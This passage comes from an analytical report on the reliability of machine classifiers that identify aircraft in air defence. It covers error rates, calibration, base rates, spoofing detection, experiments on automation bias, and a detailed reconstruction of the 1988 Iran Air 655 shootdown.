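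The same system labelled each aircraft's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, with 93% accuracy. The researchers classed aircraft as "attacking" based on whether they were closing in on the observer and pointing at it, and they gave the model measurements of both as inputs. The test therefore shows mainly that the model can reproduce the researchers' rule. An airliner that flies straight towards the observer counts as suspicious by definition.

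*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) is one of the few tests to report both false alarm and miss rates, though for a camera system that protects birds of prey from wind turbines. After training on 680,000 images, its classifier mistook 1.1% of other objects for birds and missed 0.7% of birds. An air defence classifier with the same false alarm rate per track would flag 55 of every 5,000 airliners as threats.

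General-purpose AI models can also judge pictures. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models directed small teams of drones defending a perimeter. In the published examples, a cheap model treated civilian camera drones as intruders and ranked them by how soon they would cross the perimeter. A stronger model recognised them as civilian and advised against assigning defenders to them. A few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that two models given the same task can disagree about whether a contact is a target.

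### Unfamiliar aircraft and changed conditions

A classifier usually has to choose among the classes in its training data. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* explains that, in a system that recognises hand gestures, the scores must add up to one, so the model divides all the probability among the known classes even when none of them is correct. An aircraft classifier of this kind will likewise assign a new type of drone or an unusual civil aircraft to a known class, perhaps with a high score.

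Engineers can let a classifier answer "unknown". Zhao and colleagues trained their network on nine aircraft types and then also tested it on three others. It accepted 99.75% of the profiles from familiar types as familiar. It scored 90.5% on a standard measure of separation, which means that a random unfamiliar profile would score as less familiar than a random familiar one about nine times in ten. The share of each group that the network rejects depends on the threshold. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 99.75% of familiar profiles would reject only about 17% of unfamiliar ones. A threshold that rejected 90% of unfamiliar profiles would also reject 28% of familiar ones.

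The bird classifier had a similar problem with paragliders. The test site was near an airfield, and including images of paragliders raised the false-positive rate significantly.

Familiar aircraft also become harder to recognise when conditions change. Sun and colleagues kept the type of jamming the same and changed only its timing. On the measured airliners, their own network's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, and that of an older comparison network fell from 93% to 74%. On the simulated military aircraft, another older network fell from 93% to 66%. Performance under familiar jamming did not reliably predict performance under unfamiliar jamming. This last network had beaten a rival by nearly three percentage points with the familiar timing but trailed it by nearly two with the unfamiliar timing.

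Two design changes recovered some of the loss. Sun and colleagues gave their network a calculation of how the jamming would distort the echo from a single point, and trained it to place profiles of the same aircraft type close together in its internal representation. The network scored 89% on airliners under unfamiliar jamming with both changes and 82% without them.

Real attacks can be so rare that a model scores well without recognising any. In Iraq in 2003, there were nine missile attacks and 41,000 friendly sorties, so a model that labelled everything friendly would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research quoted by Brookings, expects a real battlefield always to vary more than the limited sample used to build and test a system.

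Simulation can supply more examples, but the model then learns the simulator's assumptions. In Bhutia and colleagues' dataset, airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres a second (roughly 145 to 205 knots), which is typical of an airliner near landing and less than half its cruising speed. The simulated bombers have the same speed range, so some of the confusion between the two classes may come from the simulation. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses a collection of real and simulated radar images of military vehicles as a test of unfamiliar conditions because the two kinds of image differ so much.

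### Confidence scores

Designers often propose handling doubtful cases by showing the operator a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Trained models are often poorly calibrated. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), a radar classifier gave high confidence to many of its wrong answers. A correction after training greatly reduced the problem.

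Such a correction may stop working when conditions change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that pick out objects from radar echoes of the sea. It used measured data to compare each network's average confidence with its true accuracy as the state of the sea changed. The error rate implied by the confidence scores differed from the true rate by an average of 32 percentage points with two classes and 38 with five. The scores usually overstated the network's accuracy. With a gap of 32 points, a detector that was wrong 40% of the time would appear to be wrong 8% of the time. The networks were detecting objects rather than identifying aircraft, but the gap was caused by overconfidence on unfamiliar data, which could affect both tasks.

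Zang and colleagues propose a better estimate, which compares the overall mix of the network's answers with the mix of classes in its training data. This cut the average gap to about two points with two classes and six with five. But they acknowledge that the method can miss errors that leave the mix unchanged. If a classifier labelled ten missiles as airliners and ten airliners as missiles, the totals would look normal. The method would also help little with very rare threats, since missing all of them would barely alter the mix. And because the mix of aircraft changes when a war begins, the method could wrongly indicate that the classifier is failing.

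Even a well-calibrated score is valid only for the base rate at which engineers calibrated it. If they used equal numbers of hostile and civil tracks, a score of 0.8 means that a hostile track is four times as likely as a civil one to produce the evidence. In a sky with one hostile track for every 50,000 civil ones, a track with that score has about a one in 12,500 chance of being hostile. Bhutia and colleagues' simulated sky contains as many air-to-air missiles as airliners, so scores from it can't be read as probabilities for a real airway. Software can correct for this if someone supplies the true base rate.

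### False position signals

A classifier that relies on ADS-B, the position broadcasts from airliners, also has to detect false broadcasts, and one way is to recognise the transmitter. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network trained to tell aircraft apart by their radio signals. Its accuracy was 98% for 25 aircraft and fell to about 95% as the number rose towards 238. The dataset held 1,000 messages from each aircraft. An air defence force would need such recordings for every airliner that might pass, and accuracy might fall further with thousands of aircraft. However, an airliner broadcasts about twice a second, so the software could combine many messages before deciding. That would help if the errors were random, but not if the network consistently misidentified the same aircraft.

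A newer approach looks for suspicious sequences of messages. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) describes models that first learn the patterns of ordinary traffic and then train on examples of particular kinds of attack, with a separate classifier for each. A deception unlike any of the examples would be unfamiliar to these classifiers too.

### Why a very low error rate is hard to prove

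Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each civil track with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it makes no mistake in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If a tester sees no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so:

upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

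A hundred trials without a mistake therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. One mistake in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the one-in-a-million claim would then take about 4.7 million trials.

Collecting three million tracks would take 600 days in airspace with 5,000 civil tracks a day. The tracks wouldn't be independent trials, because the same airliners fly the same routes every day, and one that causes no false alert on Monday will probably cause none on Tuesday. Public datasets have this problem on a smaller scale. Bhutia and colleagues tested about 100 tracks per class and cut each into 20 one-second segments. If the errors on two segments of the same track had a correlation of 0.5, the resulting 2,000 segments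 per class would provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

For missed threats there are far fewer trials. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 attacks without a miss. A system that correctly recognised all nine of the ballistic missiles in Iraq would have shown only that its miss rate was probably below 28%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 33%, because it is less exact for small numbers.)

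The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. If one airliner in 10,000 has lost its transponder and strayed from its route, and the classifier flags a tenth of these as hostile, the overall false-positive rate is one in 100,000. Testers who leave such flights out as bad data could run any number of trials without seeing an error. If jamming and closed airspace during a crisis put one airliner in 20 into this condition, the false-positive rate would rise to one in 200. With 2,000 civil tracks a day, the system would produce ten false positives a day.

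Simulators can run millions of trials cheaply and are useful for finding errors. But if a classifier makes no errors in simulation, testers can infer only that its error rate is low under the simulated conditions. Testers must also repeat most of their tests when engineers retrain a model, because the new version may misclassify tracks that the old one classified correctly.

Laboratory tests may also leave out part of what a fielded system must do. *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN* classifies six known types of drone after somebody has located the drone in the radar data, so it does not test detection or tracking. Some of its results also use data from after the moment being classified, which a live system could get only by waiting. A fielded system can fail at detection, tracking or classification, so its total error rate may be higher than its classifier's.

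### What machines can do better

These difficulties do not show that a human crew would do better. A classifier does not tire, and it applies the same threshold throughout a watch. It can also work quickly. Bhutia and colleagues' system took between 0.01 and 0.02 seconds to process each second of a track. Classifiers can also make some distinctions that would be hard for anyone to make from an ordinary radar display. Even under unfamiliar jamming, Sun and colleagues' network recognised more than 89% of the profiles from the Airbus A319 and the A320, two versions of the same airliner that differ by about four metres in length.

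The strongest argument for machine classifiers is that they can check every track against live civil flight data. *FlowATC* (2026) queried a public feed of aircraft broadcasts every two seconds, covering 60 nautical miles around San Francisco Bay, and recorded each aircraft's call sign, position, altitude, speed and rate of climb or descent. Air defence software could continuously compare such a feed with its own radar tracks, whereas a busy crew might look up only the aircraft that already worried it. A match would give the crew a second source on whether an approaching aircraft was climbing or diving. But the check is least reliable where satellite navigation is jammed.

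Machines may well identify ordinary airliners in clear conditions better than a stressed crew does. No public test seems to have given a trained classifier and an experienced crew the same tracks, and crews' error rates in operations are secret. The Patriot system that misidentified aircraft in 2003 classified them by written rules, so its errors are poor evidence for or against trained models.

Public data can substitute for some of the secret figures. Researchers can use recordings of civil flights to measure how often a classifier flags ordinary peacetime traffic, though the measured rate is probably a minimum because the recordings lack most of the unusual flights of a crisis. They can also use measured radar profiles to compare how well different designs cope with jamming. There is no good public substitute for data on missed threats. Bhutia and colleagues, like others who study air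 combat, have had to simulate the attackers, and a real attacker may fly in ways that no simulation included.

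## Experiments on people who use identification aids

Armed forces often require a person to approve a launch, partly in the hope of catching the software's mistakes. Operators can fail at this by relying on the software's advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice when it is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator fires at an airliner that the software has marked hostile. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks an unmarked missile.

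To detect automation bias, an experimenter has to know which advice was wrong and whether the person could have noticed. Measuring only how often people follow the machine is not enough, because a crew whose alerts are nearly always right has good reason to accept them.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. The pictures included no airliners, so a mistake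 corresponds to friendly fire or a missed threat.

Each participant began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each answer, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member" and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and was either correct or incorrect. The instructions said either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was "still undergoing testing". Horowitz and Kahn assigned these eight combinations at random, along with a control condition in which participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

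Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was correct about half the time, it contradicted participants in about half of those rounds, whatever their skill. If participants changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in a little under half of those cases. The average participant had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice from a tested source.

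Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Participants followed a human analyst more often than an algorithm when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed the algorithm more often when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a half-trained person. Participants with little general trust in AI responded about equally to the algorithm under both descriptions, while those with more trust clearly preferred the well-tested one.

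Horowitz and Kahn's main hypothesis was that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. The table gives a statistical model's estimates of the probability of changing an answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

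| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, and the raw averages follow a similar curve that peaks near the typical participant's level of AI background. But the differences are modest, and the right-hand column depends on few people, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Also, a low rate of switching could come from either good judgement or stubbornness.

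A better measure is whether the changes helped. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Knowing about AI would not obviously help anyone judge the shape of a wing, so the index of AI background may partly reflect education or the care that people took over the survey.

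Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect these personnel to respond differently from the public. The second claim is doubtful, because qualified operators have practised far more than the five times that participants did, and in this experiment people who were better at the task deferred less.

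### Cadets at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered participants a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment, who had answered in 2022. Like the cadets, these people had attended university, and all were 25 or younger.

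The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures account for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. They are about twice the unadjusted ones, mainly because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets' lower rate is more impressive because they probably started with more right answers and so had more chances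 to be misled.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many of the aid's errors a person would catch. The estimate assumes that first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as in the practice rounds. When the aid was wrong, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in 23% of rounds and switched to one in another 8%, ending up wrong in 31%. The public would have started with a wrong answer in 48% and switched to one in another 18%, ending up wrong in 66%. Cadets would therefore catch about two-thirds of the aid's errors and the public about one-third. In both groups, nearly three-quarters of the uncaught errors would be people's own misidentifications, which the aid then confirmed, so skill at the task would matter more than resistance to bad advice. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the practice rounds had clearer pictures and no time limit.

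Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not protect them from algorithm aversion. The published counts make this hard to accept. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds, almost the same as the 1,592 in the analysis. The advice was correct in about 800 of these, and the researchers counted 718 as rejections. But if people's first answers were right about half the time, they already agreed with the advice in about 400 of those 800 rounds, and keeping their answer was not a rejection. True aversion was probably much rarer than 45%, and the counts do not show whether the two groups differed in it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm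 from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The comparison group made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the adviser's reliability. However, they had made the advice correct equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, not to the adviser's performance. In a real unit, this habit would be useful if the claim were accurate, but it would lead operators to trust a classifier too much if it had done well in tests and was then exposed to unfamiliar jamming.

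Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the recognition task, but such knowledge may still affect how people respond to AI advice.

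The survey took a median of 12 minutes and had time limits, but the cadets were in no danger and their answers could not kill anyone. They also gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a label on an air defence display may appear before the operator has formed a view. An operator with no first answer to defend might defer more. The design also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not correct an answer without first receiving advice.

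### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action when it is silent. An air defence crew complies with its software by treating a flagged track as a threat, and relies on it by paying less attention to unflagged tracks.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, measured compliance and reliance in a simulated drone-monitoring task. They gave 68 participants a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss dangers or to raise false alarms. The two kinds of error were equally noticeable, so false alarms could not have had a different effect just because they attract more attention. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. Both kinds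 of error lowered trust by a similar amount.

Yamani (2025), a co-author of this work, reports in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the imperfect aids were right 70% of the time. Differences in trust statistically explained the effect of errors on compliance but not their effect on reliance. A navy that asked its operators how much they trusted their system might therefore learn something about how they respond to alarms, but little about how closely they watch the screen when there is no alarm.

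If the same pattern holds in air defence, the choice of decision threshold would also change the crew's behaviour. A low threshold would make the crew slower to act on any alert, including a real one, and a high threshold would make it more willing to fire on an airliner that triggers an alert. This change in behaviour could cancel out a reduction in false positives. If engineers cut false positives to a tenth and the crew then became ten times as likely to fire without checking, the danger to airliners would be the same as before.

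How far crews would adjust in this way is unknown. Yamani calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high, and people may respond differently to an aid that almost never fails. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This suggests that a good record makes people check less. The surveys in nine countries and at West Point gave wrong advice in almost half of their ten rounds, so they provide little evidence about vigilance against rare errors. At the error rates of the earlier wartime example, a participant would have to work through hundreds of alerts to encounter a single mistake.

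### The US Navy's research on stress

The US Navy has studied experienced officers under more realistic conditions in its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme followed two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the commander of the frigate Stark did not engage an Iraqi aircraft that then attacked the ship, and a year later the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why officers find it hard to judge an aircraft's identity and intent. An officer with complete data would use about twelve variables, and two or three are rarely enough. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft, both threatening and harmless, fly between those heights. If a low-flying aircraft slows down,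 the pilot may be trying to get better targeting information or may have an innocent reason. When there are several suspicious aircraft at once, each with up to a dozen changing values, an officer cannot remember all the values.

The programme's researchers watched experienced teams in simulated coastal missions. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first judgement of a threat throughout the exercise regardless of new information, and others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what similar aircraft had done. Time pressure and ambiguous information made these biases worse.

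These officers made their mistakes without a classifier to mislead them. An operator who has the wrong track number, or remembers a climb as a descent, would also struggle to check a machine's label. The Vincennes is an example. Aegis's data showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a descent. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner, but Aegis could not determine aircraft types.

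The officers usually did not compare alternatives. In earlier analyses of how such teams assess a situation, 87% of information exchanges involved matching events to something familiar, and 12% involved constructing a new explanation. Matching is fast and usually works for experts, but an unusual airliner may match the pattern of an attack.

The Navy's researchers responded with a display that organised the existing data and left the decision to the officers. It plotted each aircraft's past height and distance, so officers didn't have to remember them, and an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, to treat a track as a threat, the officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon.

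Eight expert teams tried an early version of the display in a simulator, each completing two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, and the participants were much closer to real crews than survey respondents are. But more defensive actions do not necessarily mean that more airliners would be spared. Eight teams were also too few to measure how often a crew would make a rare fatal mistake, and the researchers could not tell which parts of the display had helped.

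### Deference and training

The West Point results count against Bode and Watts's view that hurried operators approve whatever the machine proposes, at least for people who can check the advice. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice only about one time in twelve, and untrained members of the public did so less than one time in five, even though they had no more than ten seconds for their first answer.

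The picture gave participants independent evidence, but operators may have none. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their main analysis because the pictures hid a feature and participants could not verify the advice. An air defence operator who sees only the radar data the classifier has already used is in a similar position. Like a second sensor that shares the first one's causes of error, the operator removes few false positives. Training can teach people to doubt a label, but without other evidence they can only follow the machine or guess when to overrule it.

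Institutions also influence how much operators defer to automation. Kahn and colleagues (2024) compared the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, two systems with similar degrees of automation. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy taught sailors that the equipment could fail and that they were responsible for the decision. Crews in both services killed people by mistake. The researchers concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, but that training, design and rules can reduce automation bias. Two services with a few accidents each are too small a sample to show which approach is safer.

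The case for training is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it properly. A fair test would randomly assign similar operators to different kinds of training, then have them work in teams at realistic consoles, where the machine's label appears first and is almost always right. It would also need to count errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues recommend some of this work, including team experiments and studies of non-commissioned officers and of officers later in their careers. These groups may respond differently from 22-year-old cadets, and many of their members have operated the equipment for years.

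## Investigations of airliners shot down by mistake

Crews that shot down airliners often believed they were about to come under attack, unlike the participants in these experiments. Governments have published long reports on two of these shootdowns, Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, that describe events almost minute by minute. Neither report is neutral, because the US military was investigating a shootdown by its own ship, and Canada, which lost 55 citizens on Flight 752, wrote its report partly to challenge Iran's.

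### Iran Air 655: how an airliner became an F-14

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, and his findings make up most of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He had no access to the wreckage or the flight recorders, which he requested from Iran, but he had the magnetic tapes from the cruiser Vincennes. The tapes recorded the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of each track, second by second, but not how the captain and his senior officers had used their displays.

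The Vincennes reached the region in May 1988 and had not been in combat before 3 July. That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the cruiser's helicopter, and at 10:13 local time the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of approaching boats. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, and climbed towards Dubai, heading almost straight for the Vincennes. Iranian fighters used the same airfield, and F-14s had recently moved there.

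Three minutes after the airliner took off, a live round stuck in one of the Vincennes's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the combat information centre, where the crew directs the fighting. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that its quality dropped, and the crew had to switch between two circuits. Captain Will Rogers kept his display on the boats, which he considered the more urgent threat, and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

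The mistake about its identity began when an operator marked the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. This was the default under a procedure that the public version of the report leaves out. The identification supervisor then queried the aircraft's transponder. His equipment showed only replies from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate, which he had set on the airfield at Bandar Abbas. He kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds, and the marker on his screen followed it out to sea. But the range gate had to be moved by hand, so his equipment was still picking up replies from the airfield.

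An operator on the USS Vincennes received at least one reply in a mode that only military aircraft use, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Air layers near the sea surface were carrying radio waves unusually far that morning, and the Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. Nobody has established which one. Iran Air Flight 655 sent only the code 6760, in a mode that civil and military aircraft share, from take-off until the missiles hit it.

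The ship's main computer recorded 6760 and no other code for this track. The military reply appeared on a separate indicator, whose readings the software did not always attach to a track, so the supervisor made the connection himself. He announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and another crew member added an "F-14" tag to the track on the large screen. The supervisor had also looked for the flight in an airline timetable, which the regional command had first sent to its ships five days earlier, but the flight was late. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

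| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just airborne | Aegis detects the aircraft |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | Supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | Reports of a descent begin soon afterwards |
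| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits the airliner |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. At 380 knots, the airliner would have covered the last ten miles to the ship in about a minute and a half.

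Fogarty listed 16 reasons for the captain's decision. Seven concerned the general situation and would have counted against almost any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that morning. They included warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend and the loss of life on the frigate Stark a year before. Among the reasons specific to this aircraft, the reported military IFF reply and descent were false. Others were true but fitted an airliner just as well. The aircraft was gaining speed, as airliners do when they climb. It was also 3.4 miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, which Rogers found suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept to the centre line.

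The aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was also consistent with its being an airliner. The American ships sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, which airliners normally do not monitor, and four on the civil distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil frequency either, because he was climbing and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

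The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft but reached a different conclusion from similar data. Some of them took it for one of the regular "Haj" flights, their name for this airline service. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain saw the correct altitude, 11,000 feet, judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. His decision was easier because his ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

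### What Aegis could and could not identify

The official record contradicts Kahn and colleagues' reading of the case as algorithm aversion. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his August 1988 endorsement of Fogarty's report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this identification was still a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

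The tapes contain the aircraft's correct altitude, speed and transponder code, but no "airliner" label that the crew could have overruled. The correct data would have helped, but someone would still have had to infer from them that the aircraft was civilian. That inference was not certain, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode, including the one that airliners use, and sometimes follow civil air routes.

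The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that none of the errors was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked the ship.

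If Crowe was right, the default label and the gunfight explain the shootdown better than the mistaken IFF reading does. His argument has some force, because nothing the crew measured could have proved that the aircraft was harmless. But it gives too little weight to the base rate. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area, while Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and their last confirmed attack was in February 1988. The F-14 was also poorly suited to attacking ships. The investigators had no record of one dropping ordinary bombs on a ship, and it would have had to come within two miles to do so. An aircraft climbing steadily along an air route with a civil code was much more likely to be an airliner, even that morning, but the mistaken report that it was descending removed the best clue for telling the two apart.

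### Why the crew reported a descent

The error in the IFF reading has a fairly good explanation, but the false report of a descent does not. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team, correctly reported the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet at a range of 15 miles. Within seconds he was reporting, and by several accounts shouting, that it was descending, although the readout at his own console would have shown it climbing.

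The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a similar readout in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. He said later that he had worked with these people before and "had no reason to doubt them". Three others supported the coordinator's account, although Crowe noted that they might not have reached their conclusions independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

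Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The coordinator had accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, and he would have expected an attacking aircraft to descend. This would explain why he made the error after the aircraft was labelled an F-14, and why the error made it seem more threatening. But the two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and their theory would have fitted almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more threatening.

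Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator or his listeners had confused distance with altitude. The coordinator was calling out the distance to the aircraft, which was shrinking from 15 miles to nine. "Eleven, ten, nine" would sound like a descent to anyone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet.

A third explanation concerns track numbers. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructed it from interviews with Rogers and from the published data:

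1. The Vincennes's computer gave the airliner the number 4474. The Sides gave it 4131 on the data link that the ships shared.
2. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert the crew to the change.
3. The destroyer Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft.
4. The British destroyer Manchester joined the Vincennes's data link and brought the A-6's track with it.
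5. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner on the screen, and reported the A-6's high speed and its descent from 12,000 feet.

The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so it cannot have been the airliner. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out the reuse of 4474.

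Other parts are weaker. Rogers supplied much of the account and had his reputation to defend. The five-second entry gives one altitude, which cannot by itself show a descent, and the published report contains no testimony from the operator who called it up. Forty seconds later the track had disappeared from the system, while the descent reports that reached Rogers came mostly after the airliner had passed 15 miles. (One operator did remember a descent starting between 25 and 20 miles, which fits Dotterway's timing better.)

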